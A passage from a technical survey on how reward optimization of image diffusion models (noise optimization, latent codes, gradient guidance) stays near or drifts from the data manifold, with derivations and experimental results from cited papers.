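The noise moves along $J^\top g = (1, 1)$, equally fast in both coordinates. Once it has moved 10 units in each, the image has moved by $(10, 0.5)$. That is 10 standard deviations in each direction, as far as the KL-penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.1$. The filter improves the direction in which the image moves but doesn't limit how far it moves.

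For an equal gain in reward, though, the noise route is safer. Raising this linear reward by 4 takes a pixel change of about $(0.01, 0.2)$ or a noise-route change of $(2, 0.1)$. The pixel change is a tenth as long but leaves the image 4 standard deviations off the surface. The noise-route change moves the image 2 standard deviations in each direction, or 2.8 overall, which is the smallest total that achieves this gain. Dombrowski and colleagues see the same pattern in photographs of faces, which pixel ascent changes very little as measured in pixels but a lot as measured in the generator's own coordinates.

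They also prove a limiting case for normalizing flows, which are invertible generators. A well-trained flow has to put nearly all its probability in the thin layer where the data lie, so it compresses the directions across that layer. As the layer's thickness goes to zero, so do the corresponding entries of $JJ^\top$. A similar theorem covers autoencoders and GANs (networks that turn a code into an image in a single pass), under the stronger assumption that the generator can produce all the data.

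In a toy test, Dombrowski and colleagues used data on a helix in three dimensions and a classifier that separated the upper half from the lower. They compared ascent toward the other class on the raw coordinates with ascent through the flow. Over 1,000 successful runs of each, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 on the raw coordinates and 0.01 through the flow. But the procedure stops once the classifier reaches a set confidence, which was 99% in the image experiments. Reward optimization usually has no such stopping point, and small steps off the surface can keep adding up.

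### Pixel ascent on learned scorers

A reward model has many inputs, and tiny changes to all of them add up. A 224-by-224 colour image, for example, has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the average size of the reward's slope per value is $m$. An invisible shift of 1/255 in every value, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, then raises the score by about $590m$ if each value moves in the direction that helps and the slope stays constant.

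CLIP, the network that the aesthetic predictor is built on, compresses such an image to 512 numbers, so a huge number of different images have nearly the same embedding. Fort and Whitaker (2025) write in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that when an optimizer adjusts pixels to make the embedding match a text, the match can become almost perfect while the image looks like meaningless noise. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), optimizing a plain full-resolution perturbation to match the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" produced a completely noise-like image.

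These patterns depend heavily on the network under attack. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) notes that unconstrained pixel optimization can exploit the quirks of one model and that the resulting images transfer poorly to others. Dombrowski and colleagues found something similar with a network that counts pedestrians in frames from a shopping mall. This network resembles a reward model in that it returns a single number. Pixel ascent raised the count without adding anyone, and the network located heads where nobody stood. A slightly larger network, trained separately, still located the real pedestrians. When they ran the ascent through a flow instead, pedestrians appeared at the edge of the frame or around dark areas, and the two networks gave similar predictions.

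Fort and Whitaker produce recognizable pictures with CLIP and no generative model by changing which variables they optimize. They write the image as a sum of layers $P_r$ at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224, enlarge each layer to full size and optimize all of them at once. During optimization they also shift the image at random and add pixel noise. Prompts such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland and Cambridge on a winter night produce coherent scenes.

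The $JJ^\top$ rule explains much of this. If $R_r$ is the matrix that enlarges layer $r$, and one ignores a squashing function that keeps pixel values in range, then

$$JJ^\top = \sum_r R_r R_r^\top.$$

The 1×1 layer alone multiplies the gradient's uniform-brightness component by $224^2 = 50{,}176$, while the full-resolution layer multiplies every component by 1, so coarse changes grow much faster than fine grain. The optimizer could change only the finest layer, as *Ensemble everything everywhere* points out, but in practice it changes all the layers together.

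So part of the protection against grain requires no knowledge of what photographs contain. Fort and Whitaker also report that the power in their images falls as the inverse square of spatial frequency, as is typical of natural images. That is a weak test of realism, because random cloud-like textures can have the same spectrum.

These attacks targeted CLIP, not the aesthetic and preference models that developers usually optimize against. An optimizer that can control CLIP's embedding this freely can very probably also control the aesthetic score computed from it. The evidence is less direct for ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, a different image-text network.

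### What the decoder rules out

Around any given code, Stable Diffusion's decoder can change the image in at most 16,384 independent directions out of 786,432. Optimizing the code therefore discards the parts of a pixel gradient that lie outside those directions, including most possible patterns of grain.

*Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim, proving that when a reward guides a latent diffusion model, the final image lies on the data manifold. The proof assumes a perfect autoencoder, whose decoder turns every list of numbers of the right length into an image on the manifold and can produce every image on it. The result then holds however the optimizer found the code, so the theorem comes close to restating its premise. The proof also assumes that the manifold is a flat subspace, which would contain even the average of any two photographs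 and any photograph with its pixel values multiplied by a thousand.

Real autoencoders don't behave like this. The random code from which Stable Diffusion starts sampling decodes to coloured noise, not a picture. Jia, Nan and colleagues use the autoencoder's failures as a rough quality measure for generated images in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024). They encode a decoded image, decode it again and measure how much it has changed. With a perfect autoencoder, that change would be zero for every code.

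A decoder limits which images are possible but has no record of how common each one is. Suppose that near some image the codes have covariance $C$ and the decoder is roughly linear with Jacobian $J$. The images then have covariance $JCJ^\top$, and the two routes move the image along different directions:

$$\text{code step: } JJ^\top g, \qquad \text{noise step: } JCJ^\top g.$$

The diffusion model supplies the factor $C$. If the decoder can produce a certain grain as easily as it can tilt a dog's head, $JJ^\top$ gives the two equal weight, even if real images almost never contain that grain. In the two-direction example, a code step through such a decoder would move the image along $(1, 20)$, exactly as a pixel step does.

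He, Murata and colleagues directly compare pixel and code steps, although the diffusion model they use works on pixels. The task was to generate faces resembling a reference photograph, using the gradient from a face-recognition network. At each sampling step, one version of the method changed the pixels of the look-ahead estimate. Another encoded that estimate with a separate autoencoder, changed the code and decoded it. The kernel inception distance (KID) is closely related to FID.

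| Method | KID (lower is better) | Face mismatch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0442 | 1.3914 |
| Steps on pixels | 0.0473 | 0.5163 |
| Steps on a code | 0.0445 | 0.5791 |

Optimizing the compressed code achieved 93% of the improvement in resemblance that optimizing pixels did, and raised KID by about a tenth as much. But the differences in KID are small, and later denoising could have repaired the damage in both versions. The autoencoder also loses some detail in encoding, so the method saves that detail and adds it back after each update. The result therefore may not be an image that the decoder can produce, although the proof assumes that it is.

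The test on Stable Diffusion itself used 1,000 generated images, each based on a random prompt and a painting whose style it should take on. Guidance reduced the style mismatch from 761 to 441, but the CLIP score, which measures faithfulness to the prompt, fell from 31.6 to 26.6. Some loss is unavoidable when a prompt calls for a photograph and the reward calls for a painting. Still, working on compressed codes did not keep the images in the typical region for their prompts.

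Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, show how distorted images can become when a code is optimized without a diffusion model to correct it. They trained StyleGAN2, a GAN, on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, then changed its codes until a classifier assigned the image to another class. One method they tested, the plain gradient ascent that Dombrowski and colleagues recommend, produced animals of ambiguous class with misaligned eyes. With generators trained on other photographs, it produced an unnaturally long human face with distortions under the chin, and a leaf with an odd pointed protrusion. The generator draws these flaws as smoothly as the rest of the image, so they don't appear as grain.

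Zaher and colleagues call such images "off-manifold", but they define the manifold as everything the generator can produce, so "outside the typical region" is a better description.

They also tested a correction that uses the inverse of $J^\top J$ to account for how the generator distorts distances. Apart from a normalization of the step's length, the image then moves along

$$J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top g,$$

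which is the gradient projected onto the directions the generator can produce, without the extra weighting by squared sensitivity. The results were closer to real animals, with an FID of 12.9 against 23.5 for plain ascent. The same correction would do harm in the two-direction Gaussian. There $J$ is invertible, the projection is the identity, and the noise step turns back into a pixel step along $(1, 20)$.

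Their own method achieved an FID of 8.3. It starts from a path between the original image and a real example of the target class, and keeps that path short, as measured by a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. When they calculated FID with a perturbation-resistant network, the gap was much wider, with scores of 46.7 for plain ascent, 37.8 for the projected version and 9.1 for their method. Ordinary FID evidently didn't reflect much of the damage. Part of their method's advantage probably comes from starting with a real example, which someone optimizing a reward wouldn't usually have.

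The reward may not discourage the artifacts that a decoder allows. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined reward models for aesthetics, human preference and prompt alignment, and found that all of them fail to penalize structural artifacts. An optimizer working on compressed codes can't produce most grain, but it can still exploit this weakness.

### Learning the reward on codes

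Jia and colleagues take the decoder out of the gradient's path. Their method, LaSRO, trains a surrogate reward that scores codes directly, then uses its gradient to fine-tune image generators that need only one or two sampling steps. For each prompt, the generator produces several codes, the decoder turns them into images, and the target reward ranks the images. The surrogate $\hat{R}$ learns to prefer the winning code $z^w$ to the losing code $z^l$ by minimizing

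$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat{R}(z^w)}}{e^{\hat{R}(z^w)} + e^{\hat{R}(z^l)}}.$$

Most of the surrogate is the first half of a pretrained latent diffusion network, with a small scoring network on top. The target reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a rule or a program.

Fine-tuning moves the generator's codes away from those the surrogate was trained on, so LaSRO alternates between updating the generator and retraining the surrogate on the generator's latest outputs. It also stops using the surrogate's gradient for images that already score far above average, and continues the generator's original training on 700,000 captioned images to restrain the reward optimization.

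With ImageReward as the target, LaSRO raised a two-step generator's score from 0.781 to 0.998 on prompts from MJHQ-30K, a dataset it had not trained on. The three other reinforcement-learning methods reached between 0.821 and 0.836. To check how the gains affected fidelity, Jia and colleagues saved each method's model every 1,000 updates up to 5,000 and plotted FID against ImageReward. LaSRO had the best curve, but they still describe an inherent trade-off between image fidelity and the target score. The 0.998 comes from the checkpoint with the lowest FID, so it reflects a decision to stop before fidelity declined further.

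FID is an imperfect measure here, as they acknowledge. They computed it against a human-curated set of images, so it can improve as the outputs become more polished, even if those outputs move away from what the original model would have produced.

The experiments don't establish that computing the reward on codes rather than images kept the images clean. Jia and colleagues also tried replacing LaSRO's surrogate reward with ImageReward's own gradient, which passes back through the decoder. The scores were lower, but the high-frequency noise that earlier work had reported with image-based rewards still didn't appear. They attribute its absence to timing, since the earlier work applied the reward while distilling a slow generator into a fast one, whereas LaSRO applies it afterwards.

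## Optimizing the noise given to a frozen model

Noise optimization keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the input noise $z$. The sampler $M$ turns $z$ into an image, a reward model $r$ scores it, and an optimizer uses the gradient of $r(M(z))$ to update $z$. This is the most favourable case for the prior, because the pretrained model still generates every image by its usual procedure.

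### The gradient's route back to the noise

Ben-Hamu and colleagues proposed a simple version called D-Flow. It draws $z$ from a Gaussian, solves the deterministic sampler's equation, computes a loss on the finished image and differentiates through the solver to improve $z$. Six network evaluations per solve are usually enough, and one image typically takes 5 to 15 minutes.

By the $JJ^\top$ rule, the effect of a step depends on the sampler's Jacobian $J = \partial M/\partial z$. Let $s$ run from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, and let $C_s$ be the covariance of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image at $s$. The denoiser's Jacobian is proportional to $C_s$, and the sampler applies the denoiser at every step, so these covariances multiply along the way. Ben-Hamu and colleagues prove that the result is

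$$J = \sigma_1\,\mathcal{T}\exp\!\left[\int_0^1 \gamma_s C_s\,ds\right], \qquad \gamma_s = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d}{ds}\!\left(\frac{\alpha_s^2}{\sigma_s^2}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{T}\exp$ stands for a product of infinitely many small factors taken in order. For a solver that takes Euler steps of size $h$, the product is finite:

$$J = \prod_{s}\left[\left(1 + h\,\frac{\dot\sigma_s}{\sigma_s}\right) I + h\,\gamma_s C_s\right].$$

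The noise level falls during sampling, so the first term shrinks every direction. The second term counteracts this by stretching the directions in which the candidate clean images differ. If $\sigma_s$ falls linearly to zero, as in many flow-matching models, the first term vanishes at the last step, and the last factor is purely a covariance.

For Gaussian data, in a direction with variance $\lambda$, the covariance is $\lambda\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + \lambda\alpha_s^2)$ and the integral is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \lambda\alpha_1^2/\sigma_1^2)$. As $\sigma_1$ goes to zero, $J$ tends to $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so in the limit $JJ^\top$ equals the covariance of the data, as in the two-direction Gaussian.

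Ben-Hamu and colleagues illustrated this by asking an ImageNet model for a bulbul, a songbird, and optimizing the noise so that the image would match 90% of a target image's pixels. The intermediate images showed other kinds of bulbul. This was an easy test because the optimum was itself a natural image, which a reward model's optimum may not be. The theorem also assumes that the model has the lowest possible training loss, which real networks approach only on their training inputs.

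### Every image has its own noise

The main objection to relying on this filter comes from Ben-Hamu and colleagues' own remark that the sampler is invertible, so that some noise produces any image whatever. It follows that

$$\max_z\, r(M(z)) = \max_x\, r(x).$$

Because $J$ is invertible, $J^\top \nabla r$ is zero only where $\nabla r$ is zero, so the filter creates no new stopping points near the data. An optimizer that never got stuck would eventually reach the same highest-scoring image whether it changed the noise or the pixels (or the code, in a latent model).

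The prior affects how far the noise has to move to produce a given image. In the two-direction Gaussian, the image $(0, 1)$ is 20 standard deviations off the surface, and its noise is $(0, 20)$, which a random draw would practically never produce. With any sampler, if random noise falls in some region once in a million draws, the model generates the corresponding images once in a million runs. An image is therefore a typical sample if its noise is a typical draw. This gives noise optimization an advantage over other methods, because researchers know the noise distribution exactly but have no reliable test for whether an image is typical.

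### What Direct Noise Optimization found

In Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), Tang and colleagues use the stochastic sampler and optimize both the initial noise and the noise injected at each of 50 steps. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, that makes more than 800,000 adjustable numbers, more than the image has pixel values. The reward rises faster than with the initial noise alone, which they attribute to finer control. This probably weakens the filter too, since noise injected near the end passes through few further denoising steps.

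They prove that small enough gradient steps raise the expected reward until $J^\top\nabla r$ is zero. In one toy example, the data lie on a horizontal line segment and the reward is height. No change to the noise can lift a point off the segment, so the optimization stops at once. This is the ideal case for the prior, and it requires data with no thickness.

That ideal did not hold in another toy model, which was trained on points spread evenly over a ring with inner radius 0.8 and outer radius 1.2. The reward was highest at $(1.4, 1.4)$, about 0.8 beyond the ring's outer edge. An optimizer confined to the ring would have stopped at the nearest point on that edge, but after 1,000 gradient steps every sample had left the ring.

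Tang and colleagues tracked how probable the noise was as the brightness reward turned the "black duck" white. They used a bound on how often a Gaussian draw would have such an unusual mean or covariance. The bound was close to zero by about step 20, when the duck looked blue. The network's errors on such noise are surely part of the problem, since the all-zero noise produced an image with nothing recognizable in it. But even a perfect network would turn improbable noise into an image improbable for its prompt.

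The bound fell far more slowly when Tang and colleagues optimized rewards trained on human ratings (the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 or PickScore). They suggest that the Aesthetic Score itself penalizes strange images, which would mean the reward is partly responsible for keeping these images natural. The protection was incomplete, though, because the HPS score and PickScore declined while the Aesthetic Score rose.

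### Keeping the noise ordinary

The obvious safeguard is to penalize unusual noise, and the simplest penalty checks its length. If an optimizer moves Stable Diffusion's initial noise, whose norm is typically 128, by 10 standard deviations in one direction at right angles to the starting vector, the norm becomes

$$\sqrt{128^2 + 10^2} \approx 128.4,$$

which is well within the ordinary range. Yet a random draw lies that far out along a given direction only about once in $10^{23}$ tries.

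That figure assumes a direction chosen in advance. Two independent draws are about 181 apart, so a move of 10 is unremarkable if its direction varies from one starting noise to the next. It becomes improbable when the reward pushes every starting noise in the same direction. The brightness reward may well do this, and PickScore seems to do it less. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) trained networks to correct the noise before generation. PickScore soon stopped rising when the correction ignored the starting noise, but kept rising when the correction depended on it. This might explain part of the difference between the brightness reward and the human-trained ones.

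Tang and colleagues penalize more than the noise vector's length. They shuffle the noise values, cut them into short pieces (pairs, by default), and compare the mean of the pieces with zero and their covariance with the identity matrix. The penalty grows as the deviations become less likely for Gaussian noise. With the penalty, an image of a "black rabbit" optimized for brightness stayed closer to its prompt at almost the same reward. When they optimized the Aesthetic Score, the penalty stopped the decline in the two held-out scores without noticeably slowing the optimization.

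But a few statistics cannot constrain all 16,384 dimensions. Adding the same amount to every value, for a shift of length 10, changes the mean by 0.078, ten times its usual sampling error, so the penalty would detect it. Adding that amount to some values and subtracting it from others in an irregular pattern would leave the mean and covariance almost unchanged. Averaging over shuffles also discards the position of each value, so sorting the noise from smallest to largest would leave the average penalty the same.

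The generated image depends heavily on how the noise values are arranged. Tang and colleagues repeated one quarter of a noise vector four times, which kept the norm about right but produced a poor image. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, started the image generator FLUX from checkerboard noise and tried to repair the noise with different penalties. Penalties on the norm and other statistics that ignore position left a strong checkerboard after 10,000 iterations. The penalty from Tang and colleagues did better but still produced unnatural textures. Hwang and colleagues' own penalty, which also compares the noise's frequency spectrum with that of a Gaussian, gave a clean picture. But it also shuffles the values, and they warn that a low penalty does not guarantee Gaussian noise.

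*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) changes the gradient instead of adding a penalty. The method splits the gradient's Fourier coefficients into blocks of 16 and replaces the gradient with the nearest vector whose blocks all have the magnitudes expected of white noise. This keeps any one frequency band from dominating an update. On FLUX, the method reached an Aesthetic Score comparable to that of the spectral penalty in 30% of the time, while held-out preference scores remained high. The constraint applies to each step and not to the noise itself, so noise-like steps could still add up to a long drift.

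### Constraining the image instead

Zhai and colleagues argue that no constraint on the noise is sufficient, and that the penalty has to act on the distribution of images. Their Proposition 1 holds that two noises can be close while the image distributions they lead to are far apart. The proof uses a one-line stand-in for a sampler, $x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \varepsilon_t$ with $|\theta| > 1$, where each $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. After $T$ steps from starting noises $z_1$ and $z_2$, the divergence between the outputs is

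$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2 - 1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T} - 1)}\,(z_1 - z_2)^2,$$

which a large $\theta$ makes as large as one likes.

The proposition is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. With $\theta = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and many steps, the factor is about 1.5, so the starting noises $-1$ and $1$ give a divergence of 6, even though both are ordinary draws and lead to ordinary outputs. Zhai and colleagues also show that tiny changes to the noise can produce markedly different images for the same prompt. But different images can all be natural, and a generator with any variety has to produce different images from different noise.

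Naturalness depends on the whole distribution of the optimized noise. Call it $q$, and let $p_{\text{noise}}$ be the Gaussian. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(M(q)\,\|\,M(p_{\text{noise}})\big) \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{noise}}).$$

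If the optimized noise still followed a Gaussian distribution, the images would still follow the prior distribution for every prompt. A constraint on the noise can therefore, in principle, be enough to preserve that distribution. But the available penalties are weak because they measure only a few properties of one noise vector at a time.

MIRA, their own method, penalizes the divergence between the images that the optimized noise $z$ leads to and those that the starting noise $z_{\text{start}}$ leads to. Since nobody can compute that divergence for real images, they substitute

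$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\left(\|s(x_t \mid z_{\text{start}})\|^2 - \|s(x_t \mid z)\|^2\right)\right],$$

where $s$ is the score at each step and $\sigma_t$ here is the amount of noise that the step injects. The derivation approximates $s$ by the distance between $x_t$ and its predicted mean, divided by $\sigma_t^2$. Taken literally, this makes each term the squared length of the noise injected at that step, so the image-space penalty would turn back into a check on the noise. Even with the network's own score, the substitute reduces each run to a single total, and very different images can share a total.

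The experimental case for MIRA is stronger than the theoretical one. Zhai and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score on 45 animal prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and ran DNO with its noise penalty on. GPT-4o compared each method's images with those of the unmodified model.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | Preferred to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5.37 | – | – |
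| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60% |
| Best of 50 ordinary samples | 6.11 | 24.07 | 56% |

DNO raised the score by 3.7 points, but the judge still preferred the unoptimized images more often than not. The human volunteers' clear preference for MIRA over DNO is consistent with this. These results are hard to reconcile with the steady held-out scores that Tang and colleagues report for the same penalty. The settings differ, but the held-out reward models may also have failed to detect damage that people and GPT-4o detected.

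MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score less than a tenth as much as DNO did, and less than picking the best of 50 ordinary samples did. Its lead over best-of-50 in the last column is two prompts out of 45. Its good ratings could come largely from changing the images very little. The brightness results are more impressive. MIRA achieved 87% of DNO's gain, and GPT-4o preferred its images to DNO's 78% of the time.

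MIRA's lead was smaller on newer models. It narrowly beat DNO on SDXL, and on the one-step SDXL-Turbo, people preferred it to ReNO, a method that penalizes the norm of the noise, in 63.35% of comparisons.

### Generators with one or a few steps

Much recent work uses models that sample in one or a few steps. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) write in *CARINOX* that gradients passed back through many denoising steps often vanish or explode, and that a one-step model avoids this. D-Flow's theorem doesn't directly cover a one-step model, which has no sequence of covariances. A one-step network trained to imitate a full sampler should inherit the filter only to the extent that it copies the sampler's derivatives as well as its images.

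Hwang and colleagues found that optimizing the Aesthetic Score was more harmful than Tang and colleagues had found. When they optimized it on FLUX for 500 iterations without a penalty, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell steadily and the images developed cartoon-like artifacts.

Optimizers can also get stuck. Kasaei and colleagues ran ReNO on a one-step version of Stable Diffusion with ImageReward as the target. After repeated updates, one image still lacked the blue book in its prompt, and a rug that should have been rectangular was still rounded. Gradient ascent may fail to find a better noise even when one exists. Their method starts from several random noises, optimizes each for a combination of rewards and keeps the best result. On two benchmarks of complex prompts, it raised average alignment scores by about 0.19, from 0.39 to 0.57 in one case, and they report that it preserved image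 quality and diversity.

When a reward has no gradient, an optimizer can estimate one by perturbing the noise at random and seeing which perturbations score well, but an accurate estimate needs a number of trials proportional to the number of dimensions. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, show that with far fewer trials, the errors can push the norm of the noise out of its usual range until the image collapses. Their method, ZeNOVA, updates the noise's direction and norm separately and pulls the norm back toward its usual value.

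ZeNOVA also changes the goal. Instead of looking for the single best noise, it draws samples from

$$p^*(z) \propto p_{\text{noise}}(z)\,e^{r(M(z))/\lambda}.$$

Passing these samples through the generator gives the reward-tilted prior, the ideal compromise between reward and prior, with $\lambda$ in the role of $\beta$. In a two-dimensional test, ZeNOVA's samples closely matched the correct distribution, whereas methods that maximized the reward under a norm constraint concentrated their samples in parts of the high-reward region. Sampling still requires a sensible $\lambda$, because samples can leave the typical region if $\lambda$ is too small.

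Kim and colleagues avoid optimizing each image separately. Their method, LeNO, trains a network to propose a shift $\mu(z)$ for any starting noise and prompt, adds some random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and rescales the result to its original length. During training it tries several random variations of each shift and reinforces those with higher rewards. If $q$ is the distribution of the corrected noise, they prove that

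$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{noise}}) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(z)\|^2.$$

By the data-processing inequality, the same bound holds for the images. Penalties on single noise vectors don't provide this kind of guarantee. However, the bound is loose. At the paper's setting of $\sigma = 0.2$, shifts of length 3 give a bound of 112, even though they are small relative to the noise, which has a length of about 128.

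On SDXL-Turbo, one correction raised PickScore from 21.93 to 22.72, ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.02 and the Aesthetic Score from 5.34 to 5.46. Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each reward, then generated eight images for each of 100 new prompts. Diversity rose or stayed within about 1% of the original model's, and two automatic measures of image quality improved. However, they ran these checks only up to training step 800, and they list a training length of 5,000 steps. The Aesthetic Score also rose by only 0.12 points, compared with DNO's gain of 3.7 on the older model, and corrections this mild might have kept the images natural even without the bound.

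## Steering the sampling steps with reward gradients

Guidance adds a reward gradient to each sampling step while the model's weights stay fixed. It produces an image in a single run, so it needs much less compute than noise optimization, which requires a complete run for every update. But the reward gradient pushes each noisy image away from where the model alone would have taken it, and the prior can correct a push only in the remaining steps.

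The result depends heavily on which image the gradient comes from. The reward model can score the noisy image $x_t$ directly, although it wasn't trained on such images, or it can score the look-ahead estimate. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan et al., 2024) works out how each choice affects data with a simple structure.

### Raw gradients and look-ahead gradients

They assume that clean images lie in a flat subspace, $x_0 = Au$, where $A$ has orthonormal columns and $u$ holds the $d$ coordinates. The score then splits into two terms:

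$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = A\,\nabla \log q_t(A^\top x) - \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\,(I - AA^\top)\,x,$$

where $q_t$ is the density of the noisy coordinates. The term with $q_t$ moves $x$ within the subspace, and the other term pulls it back toward the subspace.

Suppose the reward is linear and its gradient $g$ is perpendicular to the subspace. All clean images then have the same reward, so there is nothing to gain. Naive guidance still adds $b\,g$ to the sampler's drift. If $s$ is the time spent sampling and $t = T - s$, the sample's average off-subspace part $m$ follows

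$$\frac{dm}{ds} = \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\right) m + b\,g.$$

Guo and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, with the schedule $\sigma_t^2 = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, the final images are off the subspace by $Cg$ on average. Here $C > e^{-5/2}\,b_0 \approx 0.08\,b_0$, where $b_0$ is a lower bound on the guidance strength.

This result depends on the schedule more than the paper acknowledges. The sampling equation in the proof belongs to a different schedule, $\sigma_t^2 = 1 - e^{-t}$, under which the pull grows like $1/t$ at the end of sampling. That is enough to erase any bounded push completely, which agrees with Wang and Vastola's exact solution. But a real sampler takes finite steps and stops at a small positive noise level, so some of a late push survives.

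The alternative is to pass the gradient through the denoiser. For a target reward $y$ and a weight $w_t$, Guo and colleagues use

$$G(x_t) = -w_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\bigl(y - g^\top \hat{x}_0(x_t)\bigr)^2.$$

Their Theorem 1 proves that this guidance always lies in the data subspace, for any distribution within it and any $g$. Putting the split score into Tweedie's formula gives

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,A\left[\nabla \log q_t(A^\top x_t) + \frac{A^\top x_t}{\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

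The estimate depends on $x_t$ only through $A^\top x_t$. If $H$ is the derivative of the bracket with respect to those coordinates, which is a symmetric matrix, then

$$\nabla_{x_t}\bigl(g^\top \hat{x}_0\bigr) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,A H A^\top g.$$

The guidance is $A$ times a vector, so it lies in the subspace for any $g$. The covariance identity for the denoiser's Jacobian also implies this. When $g$ is perpendicular to the subspace, $A^\top g = 0$ and the guidance vanishes, as it should, since moving within the subspace would gain nothing.

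The theorem assumes an exact score and data that lie exactly on a subspace. Neither assumption holds for a trained network, so it reduces the part of a gradient that points off the subspace but doesn't remove it.

### How far the guided samples go

Guidance that stays in the subspace can still carry samples a long way along it. For Gaussian data with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, Guo and colleagues show that a suitable choice of $w_t$ produces samples with mean

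$$\mu + \frac{y - g^\top\mu}{g^\top\Sigma g}\,\Sigma g$$

when the target is enforced almost exactly. In the two-direction Gaussian, $\Sigma g = (1, 0.05)$ and $g^\top\Sigma g = 2$. A target of $y = 4$ puts the mean at $(2, 0.1)$, and $y = 20$ puts it at $(10, 0.5)$, which is exactly where the KL-penalized optimum was at $\beta = 0.1$. Raising the target thus has the same effect on the mean as weakening the penalty.

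Their full method runs in rounds. It generates a batch, takes the reward's gradient at the batch's average, and uses that gradient to guide the next batch. With a linear score network, which amounts to modelling the data as a Gaussian, and with suitable targets, the average moves from $\mu_k$ to

$$\mu_{k+1} = \mu + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Sigma\,\nabla f(\mu_k),$$

where $f$ is the reward. At a fixed point of this rule, $\nabla f(x) = \lambda\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$, which is the condition for a maximum of

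$$f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

within the subspace, if $f$ is concave. The frozen model therefore acts as a penalty on distance from the average image, measured in standard deviations. For Gaussians that differ only in their means, this is the KL penalty with $\beta = \lambda$.

Guo and colleagues prove convergence when the penalty's weight $\lambda$ exceeds $L$, a bound on how quickly the reward's gradient changes. They conclude that the penalty can't be made arbitrarily weak and that guidance alone can't reach the reward's maximum. But a linear reward has $L = 0$, so the theorem then allows any positive $\lambda$. The user can therefore make the penalty very weak, although the prior still sets its shape.

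A test of this geometry used 64 dimensions, a 16-dimensional subspace, and a network of 14.8 million parameters trained on 65,536 points. Without guidance, the component of the network's samples outside the subspace averaged 3.9% of the length of the component inside it. The reward depended on a single direction, chosen so that its component outside the subspace was nine times as long as the one inside. Naive guidance moved the samples much further off the subspace than look-ahead guidance did. The score came from an ordinary trained network, so look-ahead guidance's advantage doesn't depend on an exact score.

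In another version, each round also retrained the network slightly on its own guided samples. The reward reached its maximum, whereas with the frozen network it had levelled off below that. But the off-subspace error grew as retraining continued, including with look-ahead guidance. The network was learning from its own errors, with no step to correct it toward the original data. In a companion theorem, samples stay in the subspace throughout this process, but the theorem assumes a linear score network.

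In the image test, Guo and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with prompts naming ImageNet classes. The reward was the score from a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, whose last layer they had replaced with random weights, so the score was meaningless. Look-ahead guidance raised this score over several rounds, and a higher target led to a higher final score. As the score rose, the pictures became more abstract, changing from photographs with detailed backgrounds to stylized, artificial-looking scenes. Guo and colleagues report no measure of realism for these images and did not test a reward trained on human preferences. A random reward is still informative, because a higher score brought no real improvement that could make up for a loss of realism.

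### Diffusion Posterior Sampling

Practitioners were already using look-ahead gradients before this analysis. The best-known method is Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023 for inverse problems, where the task is to recover an image from a blurred, shrunken or partly erased copy. He, Murata and colleagues give its update as

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t - \rho_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\bigl\|y - \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}_0(x_t))\bigr\|^2,$$

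where $y$ is now the damaged copy, $\mathcal{A}$ is the operation that damaged it and $\rho_t$ is a step size. Replacing the squared error with some other loss turns this into guidance for faces, styles or, in principle, human preferences.

Scoring the look-ahead estimate is a shortcut. If the goal is the reward-tilted prior, Bayes' rule gives the density of its noisy versions as

$$p^*_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_t(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta} \,\middle|\, x_t\right],$$

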